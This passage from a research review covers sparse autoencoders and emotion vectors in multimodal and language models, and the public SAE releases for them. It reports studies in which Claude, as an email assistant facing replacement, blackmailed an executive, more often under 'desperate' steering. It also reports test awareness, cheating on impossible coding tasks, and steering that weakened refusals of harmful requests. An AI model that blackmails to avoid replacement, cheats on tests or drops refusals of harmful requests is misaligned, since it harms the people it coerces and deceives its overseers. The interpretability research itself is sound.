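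*VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead encourages images and texts with similar meanings to activate the same features, but uses a separate decoder for each modality. In the dog example, one feature could have the direction (0.8, 0.6) for pictures and (0.8, −0.6) for text, so it would describe both inputs exactly at strength 1. The team applied the method to models including CLIP and LLaVA, and they report better image classification and fewer invented objects when they use the shared features to align the two modalities. Because a feature can have different directions for images and text, steering an image with the text direction could still fail.

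*SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used shared features to connect two models that had never been trained together, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model Vicuna. One encoder processes both modalities. Training pushes the correlation between a feature's average score on each picture and its average score on the matching caption towards 1, and the correlation between different features towards 0. The correlation uses scores from before the encoder's cut-off is applied, so a feature's picture and caption scores could be well correlated but still fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, as in the (0.995, 0.1) example.

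The complete system scored 0.562 on CIDEr, which measures how closely generated captions match human ones, compared with 0.511 for the best ordinary connector. Absent objects appeared in 9.1% of its captions. Without the shared encoder, CIDEr fell to 0.538 and that share rose to 12.2%.

Without the module that passes the original visual features on to Vicuna, the shared features alone gave a CIDEr of 0.501, slightly below the best ordinary connector. Adapting the visual features to language also made some information harder to recover. Scores on a test of spatial relations fell from 76.1% with the original features to 65.5% with the adapted ones. These results show that aligned features can be useful, but better captions are not a measure of how many features have the same meaning in both modalities.

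### Shared activation without shared meaning in Qwen

CLIP learns to place matching images and captions close together, but a language model that generates text has no such objective. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* reports results for one such language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from SAEs trained on both image and text tokens at four layers.

The researchers compared a standard top-k SAE with a structured one with two extra penalties. They divided each image into regions by grouping patches that are close together and attend to each other. One penalty encourages each feature to be active in a single region, and the other encourages the patches in a region to use a small shared set of features. Both apply only to image tokens. At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 with the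 standard SAE to 0.594 with the structured one.

A language model summarised what activated each feature in images and in text, then judged whether the two summaries were consistent. Each table cell gives the result for the standard SAE first and the structured SAE second. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of all labelled features with consistent meanings in both modalities.

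| Layer | Labelled in both modalities | Consistent, among those | Consistent, among all labelled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

The structured SAE left fewer two-modality features, but those that remained were more consistent, which is the gain the researchers emphasise. Because there were fewer of them, the overall share of consistent features fell at three of the four layers. The penalties would suit a concept that fills one region of an image, such as a hat, but may suit emotion less well, since sadness in a photograph can involve a face, a posture and an empty chair in different places.

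About 70% of the standard SAE's labelled features responded to both images and text, so its dictionary was not split as CLIP's was. Yet only about a third of those features had consistent meanings, even though any consistency score above zero counted. In the structured SAE, one feature responded to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire", and another responded to pictures of city skylines and to descriptions of Pomeranian dogs.

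A modality score of 0.5 would not distinguish the pug feature from a genuine feature for dogs. This limits what the score can show in *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2026), where Feng, Sheng and colleagues applied it and the bridge score to multimodal language models. They wanted to know why such models are bad at retrieval, which means finding the image or text that best matches a query. In one test, where the query is a picture with accompanying text, the much smaller CLIP outperformed these models.

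Feng and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on the models' output representations of COCO images and captions. The page for the released SAEs lists Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, PaliGemma 2 and Chameleon, with CLIP and SigLIP2 for comparison. The team concludes that text dominates the multimodal language models' representations and overshadows the visual information that retrieval needs.

Whitening the representations, a linear transformation that removes correlations and gives every direction the same variance, improved retrieval without retraining the models. This suggests that low-variance directions already contained useful information. Such directions contribute little to squared error, so an SAE trained to reduce it may describe them poorly. A dictionary could therefore be full of text features because the text signal is large, even if the representations also contain visual concepts.

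### Whether the model or the SAE causes the split

One explanation for features that respond to a single modality is that the model represents visual and written concepts separately. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that embeddings of two images tend to be closer to each other than embeddings of an image and a text, so the modalities occupy different regions before any SAE is applied. Word-derived vectors also failed to steer LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions, which fits this explanation, at least for that model.

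The other explanation is that the model shares concepts and the SAE separates them. There is good evidence that this accounts for much of the split in CLIP. CLIP's original embeddings match pictures to category names with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they contain shared information. A standard SAE loses much of this information, and the group-sparse SAE recovers most of the lost accuracy on that test without changing CLIP. If CLIP kept the two sets of concepts completely apart, changing the SAE's training could not have produced that recovery on pictures outside the training data.

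These explanations can also describe the same geometry. In the dog example, one dog direction plus a modality direction reconstructs the inputs as well as two related dog directions do, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. The difference matters for interventions, because if the model uses a common dog direction, removing it should affect the model's response to both the photograph and the caption. The SAE studies of CLIP-like models mostly compare activations and directions, which doesn't show how a model uses them.

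The case for shared features is weaker for language models that take images. Their training doesn't require a picture and its caption to have similar internal representations, and the Qwen results suggest that many features respond to both modalities for unrelated reasons. If a sadness feature found using text stays inactive on a photograph of someone crying, the dictionary might still contain a separate feature for sadness in images. If the feature does activate, it might be responding to something other than sadness.

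## Coverage of speech, video and the large public releases

To study a sadness feature that responds to both words and faces, researchers need access to the SAE that contains it. Most SAEs trained on mixed inputs cover a few layers of one model. Some companies and research groups have published much larger suites, with SAEs for every layer of several models, and two of these suites now include models that accept images. There are also SAEs for speech encoders, but far fewer for video.

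### The large public suites

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four public suites and adds a fifth, for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. The two most relevant here are Gemma Scope 2, from Google, and Qwen-Scope, from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Suite | Models | Do the models accept images? | What the SAEs learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | No | Open web text |
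| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | No | Google's own text |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | No | Open web text |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Yes, from 4B up | Google's own text, then chats |
| Qwen-Scope | Three Qwen3 and four Qwen3.5 models | Qwen3.5 only | Qwen's own pretraining data, with no statement about images |

### Gemma Scope 2 learned from text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) state in *Gemma Scope 2* that they trained their SAEs on the same kind of text as Gemma 3's pretraining text. For the instruction-tuned models, they continued training on chats that combined public user prompts with Gemma's own answers. Gemma 3 accepts images, but the SAEs were therefore never trained to reconstruct image tokens.

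Researchers can run these SAEs on images. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 4B uses an encoder that cuts an image 896 pixels wide into 4,096 patches. The model averages these in blocks of 16 to get 256 image tokens, which go through the same 34 layers as the words of the prompt. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, so a face 100 pixels across takes up only about four tokens.

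The suite has several properties useful for studying emotion. Every layer has SAEs of two sizes, with about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and four layers per model also have residual-stream SAEs with about a million. For one setting at those four layers, the team released SAEs trained from different random starting points, so a researcher can check whether a sadness feature recurs across them. The SAEs for the instruction-tuned models were trained starting from those for the pretrained models, which makes features easier to compare between the two. Google DeepMind offers ten downloads, one each for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the five model sizes.

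McDougall and colleagues measured the quality of the SAEs on text, so their figures don't cover image tokens. They also penalised features that activate too often, and eliminated those active on more than 10% of text tokens. A feature could stay under that limit on text and still activate on nearly every picture, as many did in Claude 3 Sonnet. Venhoff and colleagues and Kravets and colleagues each ran layer-by-layer tests, but they used Gemma 2 with an image encoder attached afterwards, so their results don't show how well Gemma Scope 2 fits images either.

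### Qwen-Scope may or may not have learned from images

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 sets of SAEs for seven models. The SAEs cover the residual stream at every layer, with 32,000 to 128,000 features and either 50 or 100 active per token. The Qwen3.5 models accept images. Qwen describes the family as a unified vision-language foundation with early-fusion training, and its instructions for the Qwen 9B base model show how to send it a photograph.

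It is unclear whether the SAEs were trained on any images. Deng and colleagues describe the training data only as in-house pretraining data. Alibaba Cloud adds that the team sampled half a billion tokens from the pretraining data of the corresponding models. For Qwen3.5, that sample could include images or only text. Qwen's example code for the 27B SAEs gives the model only a sentence. Deng and colleagues also demonstrate only text uses, such as detecting toxic text and stopping the model from switching languages mid-answer. I think text-only training is more likely, but this evidence is indirect.

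A researcher who doesn't know what an SAE was trained on can still compare its reconstruction error on image tokens and on text, as Venhoff and colleagues did with Gemma 2. If the SAE leaves a similar share of the variance unexplained on both, it fits image tokens about as well as it fits text. The error on text is not close to zero. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested many of the released SAEs on Wikipedia articles. At layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, a Gemma Scope SAE with about 38 active features per token left 23% of the variance unexplained, and one with about 76 left 19%.

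### Steering with a downloaded SAE

Only the 27B SAEs in Qwen-Scope were trained on an instruction-tuned model. The others were trained on base models, though the Qwen team considers it reasonable in most cases to use them on the instruction-tuned versions.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, did this with Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, and used an SAE trained on the instruction-tuned model for Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the residual stream vectors at the layer they steered had an average length of 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama. Adding a vector of length 10 would therefore change Qwen's activations by less than 1% of their length, and Llama's by almost 30%. A steering strength chosen on one model can't simply be reused on another, and an emotion feature that appears to have no effect may just need stronger steering.

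They also found that a feature's effect can change with steering strength. One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model says it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. When they strengthened the feature by 1,000, none did. At 500, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. The usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for loops and odd lengths, missed some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal, so a steered model that repeats a few sad words could pass them too.

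### Training a new SAE

Someone who needs image tokens in the training data may have to train their own SAE, which is feasible for a single layer. Individual developers had published SAEs for Qwen3.5 before Qwen-Scope appeared. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* has 16,384 features and was trained on about 50 million tokens at the MLP output of layer 16. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* was trained on 200 million tokens from the residual stream. At Gemma 3's 256 tokens per image, 50 million image tokens would require about 195,000 images.

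Researchers are already training SAEs of this size on newer image-and-text models. The one in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32,768 features at layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B. Collecting pictures with enough emotional variety is probably a bigger obstacle than the computing needed for one layer.

### Prisma covers image encoders

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a toolkit for studying vision models, along with more than 80 trained SAEs. All the listed SAEs are for two image encoders, the base-sized versions of CLIP and DINO. They cover all twelve layers and have 49,152 features each. For CLIP, some SAEs were trained only on image patches, some only on the CLS token (an extra token that gathers information about the whole image), and some on both.

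None of these SAEs was trained on a language model's activations. They also can't be used with LLaVA's CLIP encoder, which is a different version with smaller patches and different activations. The training images came from ImageNet-1k, whose 1,000 categories are mostly objects and animals, so features for objects are likely to be better developed than features for facial expressions.

The SAEs for image patches also need far more active features than SAEs for text. Joseph and colleagues report 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and about 500 or more per patch for CLIP. They suggest this is partly because this version of CLIP splits a picture into only about 50 patches, while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024 tokens, so each patch contains more to describe. With hundreds of features active on every patch, the presence of a given feature is weak evidence about the picture,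 and how strongly it is active matters more.

In some layers, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction slightly improved the encoder's predictions. Joseph and colleagues think the SAE may be removing noise. For CLIP, the largest improvement with the top-64 SAEs lowered the loss from 6.762 to 6.758. Random guessing among 1,000 categories gives a loss of about 6.908, so CLIP's loss is close to chance even with the original activations, which makes it a poor measure of what the SAE preserves. DINO's loss is well below chance and also fell slightly, from 1.885 to 1.869 at layer 7, which makes the noise explanation more plausible.

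*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* also has downloadable SAEs, which are the ones that changed LLaVA's text through its vision encoder.

### Speech encoders

The broadest speech release comes from Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*. They trained SAEs on every encoder layer of two models and published the results. The models are Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, and HuBERT, which learns from recordings by predicting hidden stretches of them.

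Some features respond to laughter, whispering and background noises. More than half of the features recurred when the team trained the SAEs from different random starting points, which compares well with the SAEs for language models that Barez and colleagues describe. The team also used steering to reduce how often Whisper detected speech where there was none by 70%, with a negligible increase in transcription errors.

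Aparin and colleagues had to remove 19% to 27% of the features to erase a concept. They present this as a sign that the SAEs separate concepts well, but it also means no single feature carries the concept. If tone of voice is also spread across many features, a search for one "sad voice" feature could miss most of what the encoder represents.

Other teams have applied SAEs to narrower problems in speech:

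- *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) looks for signs inside Whisper that it is inventing words.
- *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for accents in audio codecs.
- *From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) uses SAEs to interpret speech models that detect Parkinson's disease.

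The Parkinson's study shows why researchers want SAEs for speech. The system's F1 was 82% with Whisper Medium as the encoder, compared with 66% for the best of three simpler encoders with directly interpretable features. The researchers compared the SAE's features with measurements such as the length of the longest pause and the share of silence in the recording. An emotion study needs the same comparison, because a feature that seems to respond to a sad voice may be responding only to slow speech with long pauses.

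The term "sparse autoencoder" can be misleading because papers on speech emotion recognition used it before 2023 for a network that learns features as part of a speech classifier. Those networks don't decompose a language model's activations, so they don't help test whether a text feature responds to speech.

None of these SAEs can show whether a feature found in text also responds to a voice, because the encoder, like a vision encoder, never receives written text.

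### Language models that accept sound or video

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) comes closest to an SAE for a language model that takes audio. It uses SAEs with 8,192 features in Qwen3-VL-2B and in Gemma-4-E2B, a Google model with an audio component. The experiments used only images and text, and the audio component was inactive throughout, so the Gemma SAE had no audio to learn from.

Gemma-4-E2B's design can also prevent some experiments from working. Attention carries information from an image token to later words through two vectors computed from that token, a key and a value. In this model's upper layers, attention reuses keys and values from earlier layers, so editing only an image token at layer 19, where the SAE is, doesn't change the information that later words get from it. The researchers therefore couldn't test individual image patches at that layer. Steering the emotion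 of a voice by editing only the audio tokens there would fail for the same reason, even with the right feature.

Prisma supports two video encoders, ViViT and V-JEPA, so researchers can use it to train SAEs on them. Joseph and colleagues mention video transformers when they summarize their released SAEs, but their detailed list includes none for video. They attribute the slow progress on video to high computing costs and a lack of tools.

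### Closed models

OpenAI has published a detailed account of SAEs trained on GPT-4, and Anthropic has done the same for Claude 3 Sonnet. Only the Claude study tested features on images. Anthropic also used its SAE to make Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature strengthened. Both models are closed and now several generations old. These publications don't show what the companies use internally on current models, which may include SAEs trained on images or sound.

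### Coverage by type of input

The table gives an example for each combination of input and model. "Not searched" leaves open whether such an SAE exists.

| Input | Encoder | Joint embedding model | Language model that accepts the input, SAE trained without it | Language model, SAE trained on the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Joseph and colleagues: CLIP, DINO | Papadimitriou and colleagues: CLIP, SigLIP | McDougall and colleagues: Gemma 3 | Zhang and colleagues: LLaVA-NeXT |
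| Speech and other sound | Aparin and colleagues: Whisper, HuBERT | Kaushik and colleagues: music and text | *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*: Gemma-4-E2B | Not searched |
| Video | None found in Prisma's list | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Images, sound and video together | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |

Qwen-Scope's SAEs for Qwen3.5 belong in one of the last two columns for images, depending on what the half-billion tokens contained.

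## Emotion directions found without an autoencoder

Researchers can study emotion in a model even when no suitable SAE exists. They can compute an emotion vector by averaging the model's activations on examples labelled with an emotion, then subtracting the average on other examples. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic carried out the most detailed study of this kind, on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Building the vectors for Claude

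The team listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "droopy", and had Claude write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels one of these emotions. For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in all. The team told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, speech, thoughts and setting.

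The team ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\bar{a}_e$ is the average over all the stories for emotion $e$, the vector is

$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} \bar{a}_j$$

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories share, such as being short pieces of fiction. To remove other variation unrelated to emotion, the team also ran emotionless dialogues through the model and found their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They took enough components $u_k$ to explain half the variance and removed them from each vector:

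$$v'_e = v_e - \sum_k (v_e \cdot u_k)\, u_k$$

In this invented example, the residual stream has three numbers, there are three emotions, and neutral text varies mainly in the second number.

| Emotion | Average activation | After subtracting the mean (2, 2, 5) | After removing (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (4, 2, 5) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Grief | (1, 1, 5) | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
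| Anger | (1, 3, 5) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |

If the second number measures how much dialogue a text contains, removing it is right, since angry characters may just talk more. But removing it leaves grief and anger with the same vector, so if the number also reflects arousal, this last step has deleted part of the emotion. The team found that in Claude this step reduced token-to-token noise, and that their main findings held without it.

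The stories, dialogues and test prompts are all text, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepts images. In one transcript from the model's training, the "hysterical" vector was active while Claude kept rechecking a picture for words. The activation shown is on Claude's written reasoning, so it isn't evidence that the vector responds to image tokens. The team acknowledges that the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories. They also can't rule out emotion representations that their method missed, including ones specific to the assistant character or ones that stay active throughout a conversation.

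None of these steps uses an SAE. The 171 concepts came from a word list, and the vectors are averages, as Sofroniew and colleagues also explain in their plain-language summary. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, mistakenly states that the Anthropic team used SAE features to identify the concepts. The error may come from the Anthropic paper's list of contributions, which credits one team member with early work on dictionary features that helped guide the project.

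### How much the vocabulary explains

A story about grief that avoids the word "grief" can still mention funerals and tears. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors to test how well such vocabulary indicates a story's emotion. A static word vector is a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to occur near a given word, and it is the same in every context. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order.

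Anthropic didn't release its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories from a replication that gave the same prompt to a small Qwen model for 12 emotions. On topics held out from the analysis, the word vectors distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the probability that a story with the target emotion scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Banning emotion words therefore doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. A small model may write more predictable stories than Claude does, so the AUC could be lower on Anthropic's stories.

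Word associations could also explain the layout of the emotion vectors. In Claude, the main direction along which the vectors differ correlates with human valence ratings (r = 0.81 over 45 emotions), and the second correlates with arousal ratings (r = 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues expect simple word embeddings to show a similar structure. The same explanation could apply to the valence and arousal structure that Wu and colleagues found with SAE features.

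Other results are harder to explain this way. In one test, a user says they took Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varies between prompts. As the dose rises to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before Claude's reply and the "calm" vector becomes less active. In a related prompt, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for more. Early layers show no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger one.

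Negation follows the same pattern. Early layers respond to the emotion word whether the user says they feel the emotion or says they don't, but in late layers the response to the negated version drops to nearly zero. An average of static word vectors can't reproduce this, because each word contributes the same amount regardless of the words around it.

### Changing Claude's preferences

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the team wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between each pair of activities, labelled A and B, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. They compared the logits of the two letters and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping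 with the fraud scored 583.

They then measured how active each emotion vector was while Claude read about an activity. The "blissful" vector was more active on activities with high scores (r = 0.71), and the "hostile" vector was more active on those with low scores (r = −0.74). Because this is only a correlation, they also steered Claude by adding one emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities. They left the other half unchanged and repeated all the comparisons.

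Steering with "blissful" raised the average Elo score of the steered activities by 212, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would be chosen 77% of the time after the first change and 15% of the time after the second. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector correlated strongly with that vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). This pattern would be unlikely if steering merely disrupted the model. But steering with "blissful" on the description of an activity may change how Claude interprets the activity, as well as how much Claude favours it.

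The steering was also strong, at half the average length of the residual stream vectors. In another experiment, steering at only 5% of that length was enough to change Claude's behaviour. Claude played an email assistant facing replacement and could blackmail the executive in charge. The "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, while "calm" lowered it to zero. "Happy" and "sad" both lowered it, so the pleasantness of the emotion doesn't explain the effect. The team used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version showed so much awareness of being tested that it didn't blackmail anyone in this scenario.

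### The same approach in small open models

Outside researchers can't access Claude's activations, but they can apply the method to open models. Jeong did this with 20 of the 171 emotions and compared two ways of collecting activations. In the first, the model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong recorded the activation halfway through each. In the second, the model read three prepared passages per emotion, and Jeong recorded the activation at the last token. Jeong measured quality by the average cosine similarity between the emotion vectors, where a lower value means better separation.

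Writing gave better separation than reading in all seven comparisons. For SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), the averages were 0.36 and 0.67. However, the writing condition also had more examples and used a different token position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing. The significance test (p = 0.007) covers only SmolLM2. It compares averages that each leave out one story or passage. These averages share most of their data, but the test requires independent measurements.

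Jeong also concludes that Anthropic's method fails to organise emotions by valence in small models, because the vectors for even opposite emotions, such as happy and sad, never had a negative cosine similarity. But Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, while the Anthropic team subtracted the average across emotions. Jeong's vectors therefore share a component that distinguishes emotional text in general from neutral text, which makes them more alike.

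In the invented example, if neutral text averages (2, 2, 0), Jeong's subtraction gives (2, 0, 5) for joy and (−1, −1, 5) for grief, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Subtracting the mean across emotions instead gives −0.71 from the same data. Vectors made the second way add up to zero, so 20 of them with equal lengths must have an average pairwise cosine similarity of −1/19. The positive values in small models may come from the choice of baseline, so they don't show that these models fail to represent happiness and sadness as opposites.

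The steering results don't depend on this comparison. A separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 cases, across models as small as GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The usable range of steering strengths was narrow in some models. In Llama 3.2 3B, strong steering raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, from about 15 to 1,870, and the output became incoherent. In Qwen2.5, strong steering on English prompts produced related Chinese words, such as the word for "invade" with the hostility vector. This suggests the vectors aren't tied to English, although the evidence comes from one model family.

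### One emotion space for several languages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, used artificial data containing versions of each neutral sentence in several emotions. This controls for topic better than separate stories do. They averaged the activations over each sentence and kept the 50 directions that accounted for most of the variation.

They then compared this space with eight datasets of human writing, from Reddit comments to old German plays. The datasets cover English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French, although the abstract gives the number of languages as five. Across versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, the average activation for an emotion in human writing had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.94 with the average for the same emotion in artificial text. Similarity was about as high for other languages as for English.

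These similarities need a baseline, because activations for unrelated text can be similar too. Jeong measured an average similarity of 0.69 between neutral factual sentences in Llama 3.2 3B. Comparing joy in one dataset with anger in another would show how much of the match is specific to the emotion. A more direct test is to have a linear classifier identify the emotion of human-written text from its position in the space. Average accuracy was between 39% and 47%, better than chance but far from reliable.

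Reichman and colleagues also report that 98% of Llama's neurons could distinguish sadness from other emotions, compared with 48% for fear. They take this as evidence that emotion is spread throughout the network. But they scored each neuron by its highest activation anywhere in a sentence, and longer sentences give a neuron more chances to reach a high value. If the sad versions tended to be longer, almost every neuron would appear to distinguish sadness.

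To steer Llama, the team trained a small network to shift its activations within the emotion space. On English text, Llama then named the target emotion in 83% of cases, up from 9%. The training directly rewarded the model for naming that emotion, so the result is stronger evidence of control over the label than over how the model understands the text. The team leaves multimodal models to future work, including whether language, vision and speech share an emotion space and whether emotion in one can steer perception in another.

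### Steering emotions or steering words

An emotion vector may also work by making particular words more likely. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this lexical mediation in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They made emotion vectors from Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels and had each model rate the labels for valence and arousal. They then used regression to find the two directions that best matched the ratings.

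In Llama 3.1 8B, the valence direction also correlated fairly well with human ratings of 44,728 words (r = 0.71), but the arousal direction correlated only weakly (r = 0.23). The researchers think this is because arousal depends on context, which single words lack. The arousal direction could also represent something other than arousal.

Even so, the arousal direction controlled refusals more consistently. On a set of harmful requests, steering towards high arousal lowered the refusal rate from 86.5% to 59.5%, while random directions had almost no effect. The probability that an answer began with a typical refusal word fell by a similar amount, from 89.6% to 65.4%. This fits the lexical explanation, since "I can't" appeared in 77% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant answers.

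To test whether these words cause refusals, the researchers recorded the logits of 21 typical words at the start of each answer and kept them at those values for the rest of the answer. As a control, they did the same with 21 random words. The table shows the refusal rates.

| Steering | Normal | Typical words held fixed | Random words held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 26.0% | 86.5% |
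| Towards low arousal | 90.0% | 44.0% | 90.0% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that both refusal and the steering effect collapse when these words are frozen. The table supports this for refusal but not for steering, which raised the rate by 3.5 points normally and by 18 points with the words frozen. Steering could still act through the recorded logits, because they come from the steered model.

The control, which fixes the logits of random words, is also weak. Random words mostly have low logits already, so fixing them would change little. By contrast, a word like "I" has a high logit at the start of a refusal, and keeping it high at every later word could garble the answer. The researchers don't claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism.

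A greater likelihood of emotional words in the answer can't easily explain the preference experiment with Claude, because the steering applied only to the description of an activity and the answer was the letter A or B. In coding tasks with impossible requirements, the "desperate" vector also made Claude cheat more often, in some cases without any visible emotion in its text.

The lexical explanation is more plausible for experiments that measure emotional wording, such as those by Wu and colleagues. It also matters for images, because a sadness vector found in text could make a model describe a photographed face as "sad" without changing how the model processes the face.

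### What averaging gains and loses compared with an SAE

Averaging takes far less computing power than training a full suite of SAEs. Jeong ran all the experiments on one consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Averaging also works at any layer of any open model, and it avoids reconstruction error because the researcher measures and steers the original activations.

The main limitation of averaging is that it finds only what the labels describe. It gives one vector for disgust, even if the model represents spoiled food and cruel behaviour differently, as the SAE features studied by Shu and colleagues suggest. The choice of examples also limits what averaging finds. When Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues instead of stories, they found separate vectors for the speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion. The two sets were nearly at right angles, and the story vectors were closer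 to the speaker vectors, so a study that used only stories would have missed the vectors for the other person's emotion.

Averaging also produces a vector whether or not the model has a matching concept. Even comparing two random halves of the same set of stories would give one. The vector can also reflect the habits of whoever wrote the examples. In two of the five sample stories the team shows for "nervous", a character wipes their palms on their jeans, and in two of the five for "surprised", someone's jaw goes slack. Subtracting the mean across emotions doesn't remove such details, because they appear more often with one emotion than with others.

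Testing on more examples of the same kind won't reveal this problem. The Anthropic team trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt, including emotions the character was hiding. In four of five kinds of scenario, it was right 71% to 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the team suspects it had learned quirks of its training data.

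An SAE could help check a vector for such details. Breaking down a "nervous" vector into SAE features, as Rajaram and colleagues did with a vector for objects, might show whether part of it represents sweaty palms.

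## Studies of emotion in models that take images, video or speech

Some studies of emotion in models that process images, video or speech compared the model's choices with human ratings or brain activity, which can show that the model groups emotional scenes much as people do. Others measured or changed activations inside the model. Only the second kind can show whether the model uses the same representation for an emotion described in text and one shown in a picture.

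### Choosing the odd one out

*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 2,180 video clips of about five seconds that evoke a wide range of emotions. In each trial, a model received three clips and named the one whose emotional effect differed most from the other two. The team gave it no list of emotions. They made three trials from every possible pair of clips, adding a randomly chosen third clip each time. This gave 7,125,330 trials, or 0.4% of all possible trios.

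Qwen2-VL 7B, a vision-language model, took the clips as input and completed all the trials. Llama 3.1 70B accepts only text, so it judged about 5.5 million trios from written descriptions. Online workers had written 20 descriptions of each clip for an earlier study, and each trial used one per clip, picked at random. Llama's result is therefore about text, because a person had already watched the clip and chosen what to mention.

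Qwen2-VL was prompted to describe each clip and the emotional response it evoked before choosing. Its choice could therefore have depended on its own descriptions rather than directly on the clips, in which case both models were judging text.

The team converted each model's choices into an embedding of 30 numbers per clip. The numbers are never negative, and the fitting method keeps most of them small. If $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the embeddings of three clips, the probability that the model treats $i$ and $j$ as the similar pair is

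$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

In an invented example with two numbers per clip, a funeral is at (1, 0), a crying child at (2, 0) and a party at (0, 2). The funeral and the child have a dot product of 2, and the other two pairs have 0, so the party is the odd one out with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 2)$, or 79%. The 30 entries summarise choices, and none of them corresponds to a known direction in the model's activations. They are a little like SAE features in that they are sparse and many of them have clear meanings.

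Human raters had scored the same clips on 34 emotion categories and 14 dimensions such as valence and arousal. In both models, the entries corresponded more clearly to the categories than to the dimensions, though 15 of Llama's entries and 13 of Qwen2-VL's corresponded to both. One of Qwen2-VL's entries correlated with anxiety, excitement and fear. The team counted an entry as interpretable if it correlated with any of the 48 ratings at more than 0.1. This is a low bar, since a correlation of 0.1 explains only 1% of the variance.

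A stricter test used the embeddings to sort clips into 27 emotion categories. The correct category was among the three nearest for 72% of clips with Llama's embedding and 70% with Qwen2-VL's. Random guessing would reach about 11% if the categories were equally common. Qwen2-VL, which received the videos, did no better than Llama, which received written descriptions, although Llama is also ten times larger.

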